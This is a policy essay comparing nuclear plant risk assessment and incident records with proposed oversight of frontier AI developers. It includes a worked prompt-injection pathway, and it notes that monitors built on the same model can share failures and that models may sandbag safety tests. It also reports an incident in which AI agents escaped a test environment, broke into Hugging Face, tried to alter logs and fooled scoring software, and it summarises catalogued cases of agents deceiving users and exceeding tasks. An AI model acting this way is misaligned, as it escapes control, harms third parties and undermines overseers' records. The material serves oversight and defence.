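The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) may be one reason plants became safer. It sends teams to grade plants and shares the grades with the industry's chief executives but not with the public. Owners have good reason to put pressure on a badly run plant, since an accident there would hurt them all. By the Nuclear Energy Institute's account, the median plant had 7.3 automatic shutdowns in 1980 and none in 2000. If INPO caused much of that drop, it is evidence that comparing plants can improve safety without publication. But every American plant belongs to INPO, so here too researchers have no comparison group.

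New rules also helped. Gaertner and True cite an NRC estimate that the 1988 rule on station blackouts cut the average risk of core damage from such accidents by a factor of about four. The maintenance rule, in force since July 1996, requires owners to identify the equipment that matters most to risk, set performance targets for it, and consider the risk before taking it out of service. The rule probably contributed to later gains, but it came too late to explain the sharp fall in CDF just after the examinations, unless owners acted on it early.

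Ownership also changed around 2000, when utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that sell power at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the sold reactors with the rest, before and after the sales. It found fewer fires, initiating events and serious enforcement actions, and lower radiation doses to workers, although critics had feared that the new owners would cut corners. Other researchers had found that the sales raised generation by 10 percentage points, which might have been expected to cause more such problems. Hausman thinks the new owners took better care of their plants because every day of a shutdown cost them profit. She warns that her safety estimates are imprecise and that the incentive depends on a regulator able to close an unsafe plant.

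Her result may not be robust. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated the analysis after correcting what they saw as problems with the data and method. They found a much smaller effect on initiating events, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009.

The regulator's attention seems to matter too. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen) found more safety incidents at plants farther from the NRC's regional office, even though every plant has resident inspectors.

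### The published plant ratings

Since 2000 the NRC has published a rating of each reactor that is much easier to read than a PRA. Under its Reactor Oversight Process, it bases the rating on performance indicators and the colours its inspectors give to the problems they find. It then places each reactor in one of five columns. Reactors in Column 1 get the standard inspections, those in the next columns get more, and a reactor in Column 5 may not run.

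About 75% of reactors were in Column 1, the top category, in the first year, and all of them were by the end of 2019. For 2025, Nuclear Engineering International reports 90 of 95 reactors in the top category and five in the second. This is encouraging, but neighbours can learn little about which reactors are safer from a rating that puts 95% of them in the same category. The NRC based the thresholds for many of its indicators on the industry's performance in 1997 and 1998, setting them so that about 95% of plants would have passed.

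The improvement also can't be credited to publicity alone, because a worse rating brings more inspections, which an owner would want to avoid even if nobody else saw the rating. The system may soon change. According to NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*, the agency's staff asked the commissioners in June 2025 to approve revisions, partly in response to an executive order to "reduce unnecessary burdens".

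### Disclosure in France and in other industries

The closest test of public information at nuclear plants comes from France. Since 2006, every département with a nuclear plant has had to fund a local commission of elected officials, environmentalists, plant workers' unions and other residents. The commissions question plant managers and tell the public what they learn, but can't order the managers to do anything. Their budgets range from €5,000 to more than €190,000 a year.

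Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017), in *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, asked whether better-funded commissions changed what managers did between 2008 and 2015. Comparing plants by their commissions' budgets could mislead, because a commission might get more money when its plant seems to have problems. So the researchers used budget changes that followed errors in the local authority's revenue forecasts, which should be unrelated to the state of the reactors.

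They also had to work out whether a rise in reports came from more incidents or more honest reporting. Managers have some choice about reporting a minor fault, but they can't hide an automatic shutdown, because the reactor stops producing electricity. When the commission had more money, reports rose overall, but automatic shutdowns and lost production did not change significantly. Unplanned use of emergency systems fell slightly. Bizet and colleagues conclude that an extra €2,000 a year for the commission made managers about 1% more likely to report what they should, but did not make them take significantly more care.

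The reporting effect is less certain than the paper suggests, since it is significant only at the 10% level with controls for differences between sites or reactors. *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance* (2020), a later version with records going back to 1978, again found better compliance and "little or no direct effect on safety".

Results for pollution are more favourable. Bizet and colleagues cite a 2014 review by Shimshack, which concluded that public disclosure made polluting firms comply better with the rules and cut their emissions. The best-known American scheme of this kind is the Toxics Release Inventory. Since the late 1980s, it has required many factories to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures for each site. Factories may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a lower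 figure could reflect a new estimation method, as a lower CDF can.

Nuclear risk figures lack several features that make pollution reports useful:

| | Toxics Release Inventory | CDFs of American plants | NRC plant ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the public gets new figures | Every year | Once for all plants, in the 1990s, then mostly when an owner asks the NRC for something | Every quarter |
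| Can outsiders compare sites? | Yes, for the same chemical | Poorly, because methods and scope differ | Yes, but nearly all get the same rating |
| Can outsiders check the figure? | Partly, by sampling air and water | Hardly, without the model | Partly, because shutdowns are visible |

A factory manager can also see a tonne of solvent leaving the site and find a way to stop it. A nuclear plant manager who wants a lower core damage frequency (CDF) can repair something, but can also ask the analysts to redo their estimate, which could lower the figure without any change to the plant.

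### The reward for a low number

Owners have reasons to prefer the second option. They can get requirements relaxed more easily when a plant's CDF is below the NRC's working value, and at Watts Bar and Pickering A new calculations brought high results down to or close to the relevant goal. Owners' low estimates for Lochbaum's ten serious violations are further evidence, because the gap between them and the NRC's figures is probably too large to result only from his choice of cases.

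The spread of results also fits this suspicion. The highest CDF was 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ in the early examinations but about 10⁻⁴, almost exactly the working value, in the later estimates that Siu and colleagues collected. Owners may have repaired the worst plants or refined the calculations until the estimates met that value, and either would produce this pattern. A researcher could test which happened by checking whether reactors just under the working value have fewer recorded failures than their owners' earlier, higher estimates implied.

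It is less clear that publication is to blame. The NRC, which grants the permissions, reads the figures whether or not the public does. Optimism also can't explain most of the fall in NEI's rerun, which used the regulator's models throughout. In France, more public scrutiny led managers to report more incidents. They would probably have reported fewer if publicity mainly encouraged them to look good. But the French commissions could ask about particular events, and managers risked prosecution for hiding them. An owner who chooses a favourable but defensible assumption in a model that nobody outside can run risks much less.

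## A required self-examination for frontier AI developers

Most of the documented repairs at American reactors in the 1990s resulted from the NRC's order that owners examine their own plants. A government could give frontier AI developers a similar order. Several laws and company policies already lead developers to assess the risk of a catastrophe and publish part of the result.

### What developers publish in late 2026

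The main American law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Its strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

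The company keeps the full assessments internal. Normally every three months, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, which the public can't see. The company may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive details in what it publishes, but it generally has to describe what it removed and why. None of these duties requires the company to state a probability, so it could comply by writing that it considers the risk low, provided it has reasonable grounds for saying so.

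New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the frameworks and transparency reports under the New York and California laws as identical.

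The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary. Developers who sign it send a Safety and Security Model Report to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary only if that would help manage the risk. They have to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but may use words rather than numbers. The AI developer Anthropic rewrote its own policy in February 2026 around regular Risk Reports, which it publishes with redactions.

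| Rule or policy | What the public sees | Who sees the full text | Does it hold a probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of assessments and results | The company | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | The same | The company | Not required |
| EU code of practice | A summary, in some cases | The AI Office | An estimate, which may be in words |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | A redacted report | Anthropic, and outside reviewers in some cases | Early reports used phrases such as "very low" |

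Under SB 53, the public can learn a developer's conclusion without getting any figure to compare with another developer's. Readers of the American plant examinations got much more, including a core damage frequency (CDF), event trees and a list of assumptions.

The April 2024 version of the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would have gone further by setting up a state division to review developers' annual reports and publish summarised findings. The governor vetoed the bill. A committee of the California Assembly described its successor, SB 53, as much narrower and "very light-touch".

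### Risk assessment adapted to AI

A developer ordered to examine itself would need a method, and Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose one based on PRA in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Assessors start with what an AI system can do, what it knows, and what tools and access it has. They trace how each of these could lead to harm, and also work backwards from possible harms, as in a fault tree. They consider both the mistakes the system might make and the dangerous things it might do well.

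One of their examples is an assistant that answers questions by searching a store of documents. The table follows their six-part pathway, but the filter and all the numbers are invented.

| Part of the pathway | In this example | Chance in one year, given the rows above |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The assistant can add outside documents to its store | 1 |
| First hazard | An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions | 0.5 |
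| Intermediate step | The document gets past a filter and into the store | 0.3 |
| Propagation | A routine question brings up the document, and the assistant follows the instructions | 0.2 |
| Final hazard | The assistant sends confidential data to the attacker before anyone stops it | 0.1 |
| Harm | Private information gets out | – |

Multiplying the chances gives 0.003, or about 1 in 330 per year. The evidence for the filter's 0.3 might come from a red team, a group of testers who attack the system. If they got past the filter in 30% of attempts, the assessors would still have to judge how closely the test resembled a real attack.

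The assessors report this pathway's likelihood as a band, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, instead of the figure 0.003. Most likelihood bands cover a factor of ten. Severity also has six bands, from one death to 500 million or more, with equivalents for other kinds of harm. A leak that cost $50 million would fall in the lowest severity band. The method's lookup table gives this combination of likelihood and severity a risk level of 3 on a scale from 0 to 9.

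Wide bands suit estimates as rough as these, but the method has a weakness in how it combines scenarios. The overall result is the highest risk level of any single scenario, whereas a CDF is a sum. Ten separate pathways like this one would together have a likelihood of about 3% a year. A single scenario with that likelihood would score 4, but the report card would still show 3. Ontario Power Generation had a similar advantage at Pickering when it compared each hazard with the safety limit separately. A regulator using this method should ask for a total as well.

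Wisakanto and colleagues also acknowledge that people are poor at telling very small probabilities apart, that few assessors are qualified, and that two teams may not reach the same answer. When members of a team disagree widely, they compare their reasons and keep the highest estimate that someone can justify. The tool for applying the method was still an early test version when Wisakanto and colleagues described it.

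### What the order would contain

The NRC's 1988 letter supplies much of the structure for an AI order, but some parts have no nuclear model.

| Part | Proposal | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Sworn answers to a regulator that can restrict a model | Nuclear |
| Scope | Developers above California's thresholds, including models they use only internally | AI law |
| Harmful end state | Three kinds of dangerous conduct by a model | AI law, adapted by inference |
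| Methods | PRA, a safety case, or another method the regulator accepts | Nuclear structure, AI methods |
| Vulnerability | One definition for every developer | Inference from what went wrong in the 1990s |
| Staff | The developer's own engineers do the analysis, and colleagues review it | Nuclear |
| Review | The regulator reads the full text and repeats some tests | Nuclear and AI proposals; repeating tests is inference |
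| Summary | A published comparison that names each developer | Nuclear and California's vetoed bill |
| Updates | Every year, and whenever a model changes substantially | AI law and proposals; the yearly repeat is inference |

The legal basis is the hardest part to copy, because American developers, unlike reactor owners, don't need a licence that a regulator could revoke. New York may offer a partial substitute. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* describes a new office in the state's financial regulator that will enforce parts of the RAISE Act. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, that office may adopt rules to implement the Act. But the Act's transparency reports contain only summaries, so a developer could argue in court that a rule requiring a full examination exceeded the Act.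 A new law that explicitly required the examination would be safer. The EU is better placed, because its AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from developers and, as a last resort, restrict or withdraw a model.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Catastrophic Liability* that a cap on liability like the one in the Price-Anderson Act could encourage AI developers to seek certification of their safety practices. However, the cap would reduce the developer's share of the cost without reducing the possible damage.

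The order should cover models that a company uses internally, because Kierans and colleagues warn that developers may run their most advanced systems internally for long periods. It should also cover the filters, monitoring and account checks around the model, because the developer can repair these most easily.

For the end state, California's definition of catastrophic risk is a useful start. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

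- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition combines the model's conduct with the resulting deaths and losses, which nuclear analysts would treat separately. The conduct corresponds to core damage, while the deaths and losses belong in a Level 3 analysis. A developer can study how well its safeguards prevent the conduct, but it knows much less about how many people a weapon would then kill. The first examinations should therefore stop at the conduct, as most American PRAs stopped at core damage or the release of radioactivity.

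The order could let developers choose their method, as the NRC did. One alternative to PRA is a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer writes it and an independent reviewer checks it. The paper's illustration sets a limit of 1 in 10 million per year on the chance that a system causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Nobody could confirm from experience that a system meets this limit, because ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. Critics quoted in the paper say that safety cases give false assurance. Whichever method a developer chooses, the regulator should require a list of the most likely pathways and the evidence for each step, so that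 outsiders can compare developers.

### Defining a vulnerability

An AI regulator could avoid the inconsistent definitions of the 1990s by setting one that doesn't depend on an accurate total. For example, a developer would have to report a vulnerability if:

- a single pathway makes up at least half of its estimated total;
- only one safeguard stands between a user and the harmful end state;
- one fault could defeat several safeguards together.

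The last test is for the AI equivalent of the shared electrical panel. Suppose a model fails to refuse one dangerous request in 100, and a second AI system that monitors its answers also misses one in 100. If the failures are independent, one dangerous request in 10,000 gets past both. But the developer may have built both from the same underlying model, so wording that gets past one may also get past the other. If one dangerous request in 1,000 gets past both for this reason, the combined failure rate rises to about 11 in 10,000. The developer could find this weakness by testing the monitor on attacks that had already worked on the model, and might fix it by building the monitor from a different model.

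Some developers might avoid writing down a vulnerability for fear that someone would later use it against them in court. Kierans and colleagues argue that good documentation reduces a company's liability, because American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable and not merely by what is customary. That is plausible if the developer promptly fixes the weaknesses it lists, but a record of a weakness it ignored would greatly help the other side's lawyers.

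### Doing and checking the work

The people who train the model and build its safeguards should take part in the examination, for the same reason the NRC wanted plant engineers to. If a developer had its own AI write most of the analysis, its staff would learn little, and the result would depend partly on the system being examined. Kierans and colleagues also cite research on Japanese nuclear governance before Fukushima, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance. They want AI companies to record their safety trade-offs and the reasons for them.

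The regulator would need the full text, since a summary could leave out the most important assumption. It should also check more than the NRC did, for example by repeating some of the developer's tests. Buhl and colleagues warn that neither regulators nor companies yet have the capacity to review safety cases well. The public could read everything except instructions for carrying out an attack, and California's rule that developers explain their redactions would help outsiders see what was missing.

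At the current pace of AI development, a single three-year examination like the NRC's would describe models that the developer had already replaced. California requires developers to review their frameworks every year and publish new summaries when they substantially modify a model. The sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues allows for some further training and for a year of improvement in prompts and supporting software. If the system goes beyond that, the developer has to write a new case.

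The cost should be manageable. At an assumed $200 an hour, the 8,100 hours the NRC allowed for each response would cost $1.6 million, or about 0.3% of revenue for the smallest company covered by SB 53's main duties. An AI examination could easily take several times as long, because the methods are new.

### Where reactors and AI systems differ

A risk assessment can find weaknesses even without failure rates for the catastrophe it examines. The most obvious objection to requiring one is that nobody has those rates for catastrophes caused by AI, but nobody had them for core damage in the early 1970s either, and the Reactor Safety Study still uncovered the check valve problem. The NRC later withdrew its support for the study's overall risk estimate, so this precedent gives little reason to trust an assessment's total.

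The reactor analysts had records for ordinary pumps and valves. AI developers lack such records, but they can partly make up for this by running many tests of their safeguards. If 3,000 attempts to get past a filter all fail, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 would succeed. But this holds only for attacks like the ones the developer tried.

Wisakanto and colleagues explain that nobody can divide a neural network into components with their own failure rates, as engineers can with a power plant. Developers can also change a model's behaviour by training it further. A practical answer is to treat the model as a single component, estimate its failure rate from tests, and use fault trees for the safeguards around it. This analysis will reveal little about why the model fails, but it can show which safeguards depend on each other.

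Analysts also need a unit to replace the reactor-year. If 1,000 companies use the assistant from the earlier example and each has a 0.003 chance of a leak per year, three leaks are expected a year. The leaks wouldn't be independent, because a document that causes one copy of the assistant to leak data could do the same to the others. The order would have to specify whether an estimate covers one customer or all of them.

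Users may also discover abilities that the developer missed, since failing a test doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. Updating the examination regularly helps if the developer controls access to the model and can add safeguards or withdraw it. It helps much less if anyone can download the model, because users can remove its safeguards and the developer can't recall the copies. The examination of a downloadable model should assume from the start that the safeguards are gone.

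Attackers also make the estimates less reliable because they can change their methods. Suppose the attacker in the example plants ten documents instead of one. If each has an independent 30% chance of passing the filter, at least one will get through 97% of the time. If the attacker also improves the hidden instructions until the assistant follows them 80% of the time, the yearly chance of a leak rises from 0.003 to about 0.04, although the developer's system hasn't changed.

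A more useful figure to report would be the chance that a determined attack succeeds, which is about 8% here (0.97 × 0.8 × 0.1). Like a conditional core damage probability (CCDP), it assumes the first event has happened, so the developer doesn't have to guess how many people will attempt an attack.

The model itself may also distort the evidence. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, expect highly capable models to be able to underperform deliberately on safety tests, which a pump in a nuclear plant cannot do. No number of ordinary tests would settle this, so a developer should state what its risk estimate would be if the test results were misleading.

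Finally, the NRC could compare 75 submittals, but only a handful of companies develop frontier AI. An AI regulator would have no reliable average, and comparing developers wouldn't reveal a flaw they all shared, like the reactor owners' untraceable clean-up costs. But with only five or ten examinations to read, the regulator could study each one far more closely than the NRC did.

### Doubts about publishing numbers

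Some specialists doubt that the field is ready for standard methods. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find no stable scientific consensus and think that some emerging practices may undermine established risk management. Two of the paper's authors helped develop the PRA method for AI. Without agreed methods, a difference between two developers' figures might reflect differences between the analysts more than differences between the models, as apparently happened at Callaway and Wolf Creek. A published limit would also give developers a reason to adjust their assumptions until their figures met it.

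These are good reasons not to set a pass mark in the first round of examinations, but weaker reasons to leave out numbers altogether. A claim that a risk is "low" is at least as easy to adjust as a number, and harder to dispute.

Collman and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that companies avoid numbers and so appear more confident than they should. They reviewed five companies' frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025. No company stated how much risk it would accept after taking precautions, or how it planned to quantify the risk. They wrote that a company should estimate the risk from every source, including dangers nobody has thought of, even if the number is a guess. Rogero, a co-author, also worked on the PRA method.

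One of their examples is Anthropic's March 2025 policy. The company wrote that it did not understand the risks of highly persuasive models well enough to include them in its commitments, yet it also promised a compelling case that none of the threats it had not evaluated posed a substantial risk. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but the criticism applies to any assessment that covers only the dangers the developer understands.

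A list of known risks can make unlisted ones look negligible. But an estimate of the risk from unknown dangers would be nearly impossible to check, and reactor analysts never found a way to calculate what they had overlooked. The order should instead require each developer to publish which threats it has left out and why. Anthropic's list would have included highly persuasive models, and outsiders could have asked when the company expected to examine them.

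Collman and colleagues also believe honest estimates would show that developers should stop building more powerful systems. An order modelled on the NRC's would not be enough in that case, because the NRC already considered existing plants safe enough, and no regulator has reached that conclusion about frontier AI models. If an examination found a high chance of catastrophe, the regulator would need the power to stop the model's use and a standard for deciding when to do so.

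## Incident records and rights of challenge for frontier AI

Outsiders could test a reactor owner's claims without relying on the owner's goodwill. They could compare risk estimates with the NRC's record of accident precursors, or contest an analysis in a licensing hearing before judges who had to give reasons for their decisions. AI has the beginnings of an incident record, with most reporting voluntary, but almost nothing like a licensing hearing.

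### How the 2026 intrusions came to light

The best-documented AI incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

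| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Activity that later led to the intrusion begins inside OpenAI |
| 8–13 July | The main attack takes place |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
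| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI and a team of outside investigators publish their reports |

The victim therefore reported the incident before the company responsible knew of its own part. OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company conceded that some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response.

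Anthropic reported its own cases, but it also did so late. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest of which took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

A legal deadline would not have made OpenAI disclose the incident sooner. Illinois will soon require developers to report certain incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one occurred. OpenAI went public a day after it found the evidence, so it would have met that deadline. Most of the delay came from OpenAI not noticing the incident. A reactor shutdown is hard to miss, but a developer may learn what its agents did only by reading their logs.

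Those logs may also be unreliable because AI systems can try to alter records of their own actions, a problem NRC analysts did not face with plant equipment. The agents in the July incident tried to do this, mainly to fool the software that scored the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI systems, argued in October that developers should protect their logging tools as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

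### Which incidents a developer must report

Illinois's governor signed the state's AI safety law on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). California and New York have similar laws. The engrossed bill that preceded the signed law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

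- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

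Only the last kind can be a near miss. The July intrusion might qualify, but OpenAI could have argued that the agents were deceiving the scoring software rather than the company, or that the risk of catastrophe had not increased.

This puts the threshold in the wrong place for a precursor record. Reactor owners report a wide range of failures, and the NRC's staff then decide which ones matter. Under the Illinois bill, the developer makes the first and most important decision, which is whether an event meets the definition. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that aviation, healthcare and industrial operations collect extensive data on near misses as well as accidents. An AI law could do the same by requiring developers to report specific observable events, such as a model leaving its test environment, entering another organisation's systems or altering its logs, whether or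 not anyone was hurt.

A developer might also fail to report something its staff know about. The NRC identified one of its 2024 precursors through an inspection rather than an owner's report. AI developers have no resident inspectors, but the Illinois bill protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation to the state's attorney general.

### Putting a number on severity

A precursor's score is the chance that it would have ended in core damage. To score AI incidents, an analyst first has to choose an outcome to replace core damage. Dangerous conduct by a model is a sensible choice for a developer's self-examination, but the July intrusion was itself a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, so it would score 1 on that measure, as Three Mile Island does for core damage, and so would a trivial break-in by a model. To distinguish the two in an incident record, the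 analyst has to use a worse outcome, such as the 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in the state laws.

The next table shows two analysts scoring the same intrusion. All the numbers are invented.

| What else would have to happen | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| The agents reach a system that could cause harm on that scale | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| They do something destructive there | 0.01 | 0.1 |
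| Nobody stops them in time | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Chance that the intrusion would have ended in catastrophe | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻³ |

The two scores differ by a factor of 150. On the NRC's scale, the first would make the intrusion an ordinary precursor, and the second would put it in the agency's report to Congress.

Experiments could narrow the uncertainty in the second row. Suppose researchers ran the same model in 300 simulated versions of the incident, each with a vital system within reach, and it did something destructive in nine. The rate would be 3%, with a 95% confidence range of about 1.5% to 6%, so both analysts' figures would be wrong. This assumes the model behaves the same way in a simulation as in a real incident, which it might not if it can tell it is being tested.

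METR has asked for investigators of AI incidents to have enough access to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour, and find out whether an agent would have done something worse in slightly different circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It also wants them to interview staff and search the training data for the cause.

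Nobody could do this for the main model in the July incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the intrusion primarily to a research model that the company used only internally. OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the model, and told the outside investigators that even its own researchers couldn't use it. This was a reasonable precaution, but it left investigators without the best evidence of how much worse the incident could have been. A regulator could require developers to keep a copy of such a model that investigators can run in a secure facility.

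Without such tests, outsiders have had to judge severity in words. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot".

### METR's catalogue of incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is the closest thing to a precursor record for frontier AI. It lists 44 cases of agents acting clearly against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task. Both scales have four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. This is similar to how the NRC assesses which safeguards were left, although METR doesn't convert its scores into probabilities.

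Twenty-five of the cases involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. The agent did not effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence in any of the cases, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught them all.

The catalogue is much less complete than the NRC's record. Eighteen cases come from METR's own tests, and METR picked the most interesting after a quick review of more than 100 instances of cheating. Two came anonymously from companies. The other 24 come from public documents, 21 of them from reports that Anthropic published about three of its models. Ranking developers by number of incidents would therefore penalise the one that disclosed most. The French monitoring commissions learned something similar when reports from nuclear plants rose as managers became more honest. METR also warns that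 it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

The catalogue also has no equivalent of the reactor-year. If agents do ten times as much work next year and cause five times as many incidents, their incident rate will have halved, but the total will make them look less safe. For anyone to calculate this rate, developers would have to publish how much work their agents do, for example in hours of running time.

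Other researchers look for incidents without the companies' help. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) use public information to detect cases of AI systems covertly pursuing their own goals. They do this partly because behaviour in staged tests may not occur in real use. Such searches can reveal what users see and post, but probably not what happens inside a developer's test environment.

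The official record will be harder to use. A developer's incident report to Illinois needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description, which is too little to score the incident. The bill exempts these reports from the state's freedom of information law. From 2029 the state will produce a yearly report for legislators and the governor with "anonymized and aggregated" information. The NRC, by contrast, lets anyone look up precursors by plant. Outsiders would want the record mainly to compare a developer's incidents with its published risk assessment, and anonymity would prevent that.

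### Investigators who need permission

NRC analysts don't need an owner's consent to score an event. AI investigators usually need the developer's, and the developer sets the terms.

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the July incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say they worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They read reasoning and actions from about 1,300 agent transcripts and took no payment. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, however, OpenAI chose the period to examine and could redact non-public information, and earlier episodes during training were out of scope. The investigators reported that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they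 noted it.

Some readers thought these terms were far too restrictive. In the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong, one complained that the investigators could answer only seven set questions, none of which asked why the behaviour arose. Another wanted them to have the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have. Others noted that the investigators had relied heavily on an OpenAI model to read the transcripts, and that this model had played a minor part in the incident. It tended to describe the agents' conduct too favourably. One commenter defended OpenAI, pointing out that it had planned for two days of work and twice invited the team back when the data proved inadequate.

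The investigation was still useful because it corrected the public account. Early reports said the agents had broken in to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce answers and wanted to learn how the scoring worked so they could trick it. A developer that believed the first explanation might have focused on hiding the answers better.

The need for companies' consent also limits broader reviews. METR assessed several companies' internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and any of the companies could have withdrawn partway through for any reason.

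### Who can make a developer answer

As an intervenor in the Indian Point case, New York State used internal documents, called its own expert witness and got a written decision that it could appeal. No one can do all of this to challenge an AI developer's published risk assessment before harm occurs.

| Who asks | Documents | Experts | Reasoned decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervenor in an NRC hearing | Yes, within the hearing's limits | Its own | Yes, with a right of appeal |
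| Illinois attorney general | A redacted audit, and more through a lawsuit | Its own, in court | Only if a court rules |
| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | All that the audit reasonably needs | Its own | A published report, with redactions |
| Auditor under the White House accord | By agreement | Its own | A report to a board committee |
| Embedded evaluator | By agreement | Its own | Often a published review, but no order |
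| Injured person in court | Yes, through the lawsuit | Their own | Yes, unless the case settles |
| Congressional committee | Can demand them | Can call witnesses | No duty to decide |

Under the Illinois bill, the attorney general can sue a developer for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. The penalty is up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. This is the most direct legal check on the content of a published assessment, but the bill gives nobody else the right to sue. Members of the public can report incidents, but the state must review only those reported by developers. A federal executive order from June 2026 asks developers for a month's access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). That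 access could help officials test a model, but it gives outsiders no way to contest the model's risk assessment.

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site without taking notes. This is better access than New York had. The developer pays the auditor, but can't make the payment depend on the result. However, the auditor's task is to check whether the developer has followed the law's requirements and its own safety framework, so a developer could pass with a badly mistaken risk estimate. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted audit.

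The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker. Six AI companies signed it (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each agrees to have an outside auditor or evaluator check whether its controls and monitoring work, and to report the results to an independent committee of its board. The accord is voluntary, and the government neither appoints the auditor nor sets a method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). INPO's confidential plant grades may have improved safety, but INPO shared them with the heads of rival companies, whereas the accord's auditors report to the company they examined.

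*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more demanding system with four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out serious deception. The top two levels aren't yet feasible. The paper also calls for rules to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and for a body to audit the auditors. It argues that publishing more information can't replace audits, because many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

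That is a good argument for having auditors, but it doesn't make challengers unnecessary. New York had a reason to follow the citations for Indian Point's clean-up costs to the end, which is how it discovered that the source was missing. An auditor who needs to be hired again next year has less reason to check that thoroughly.

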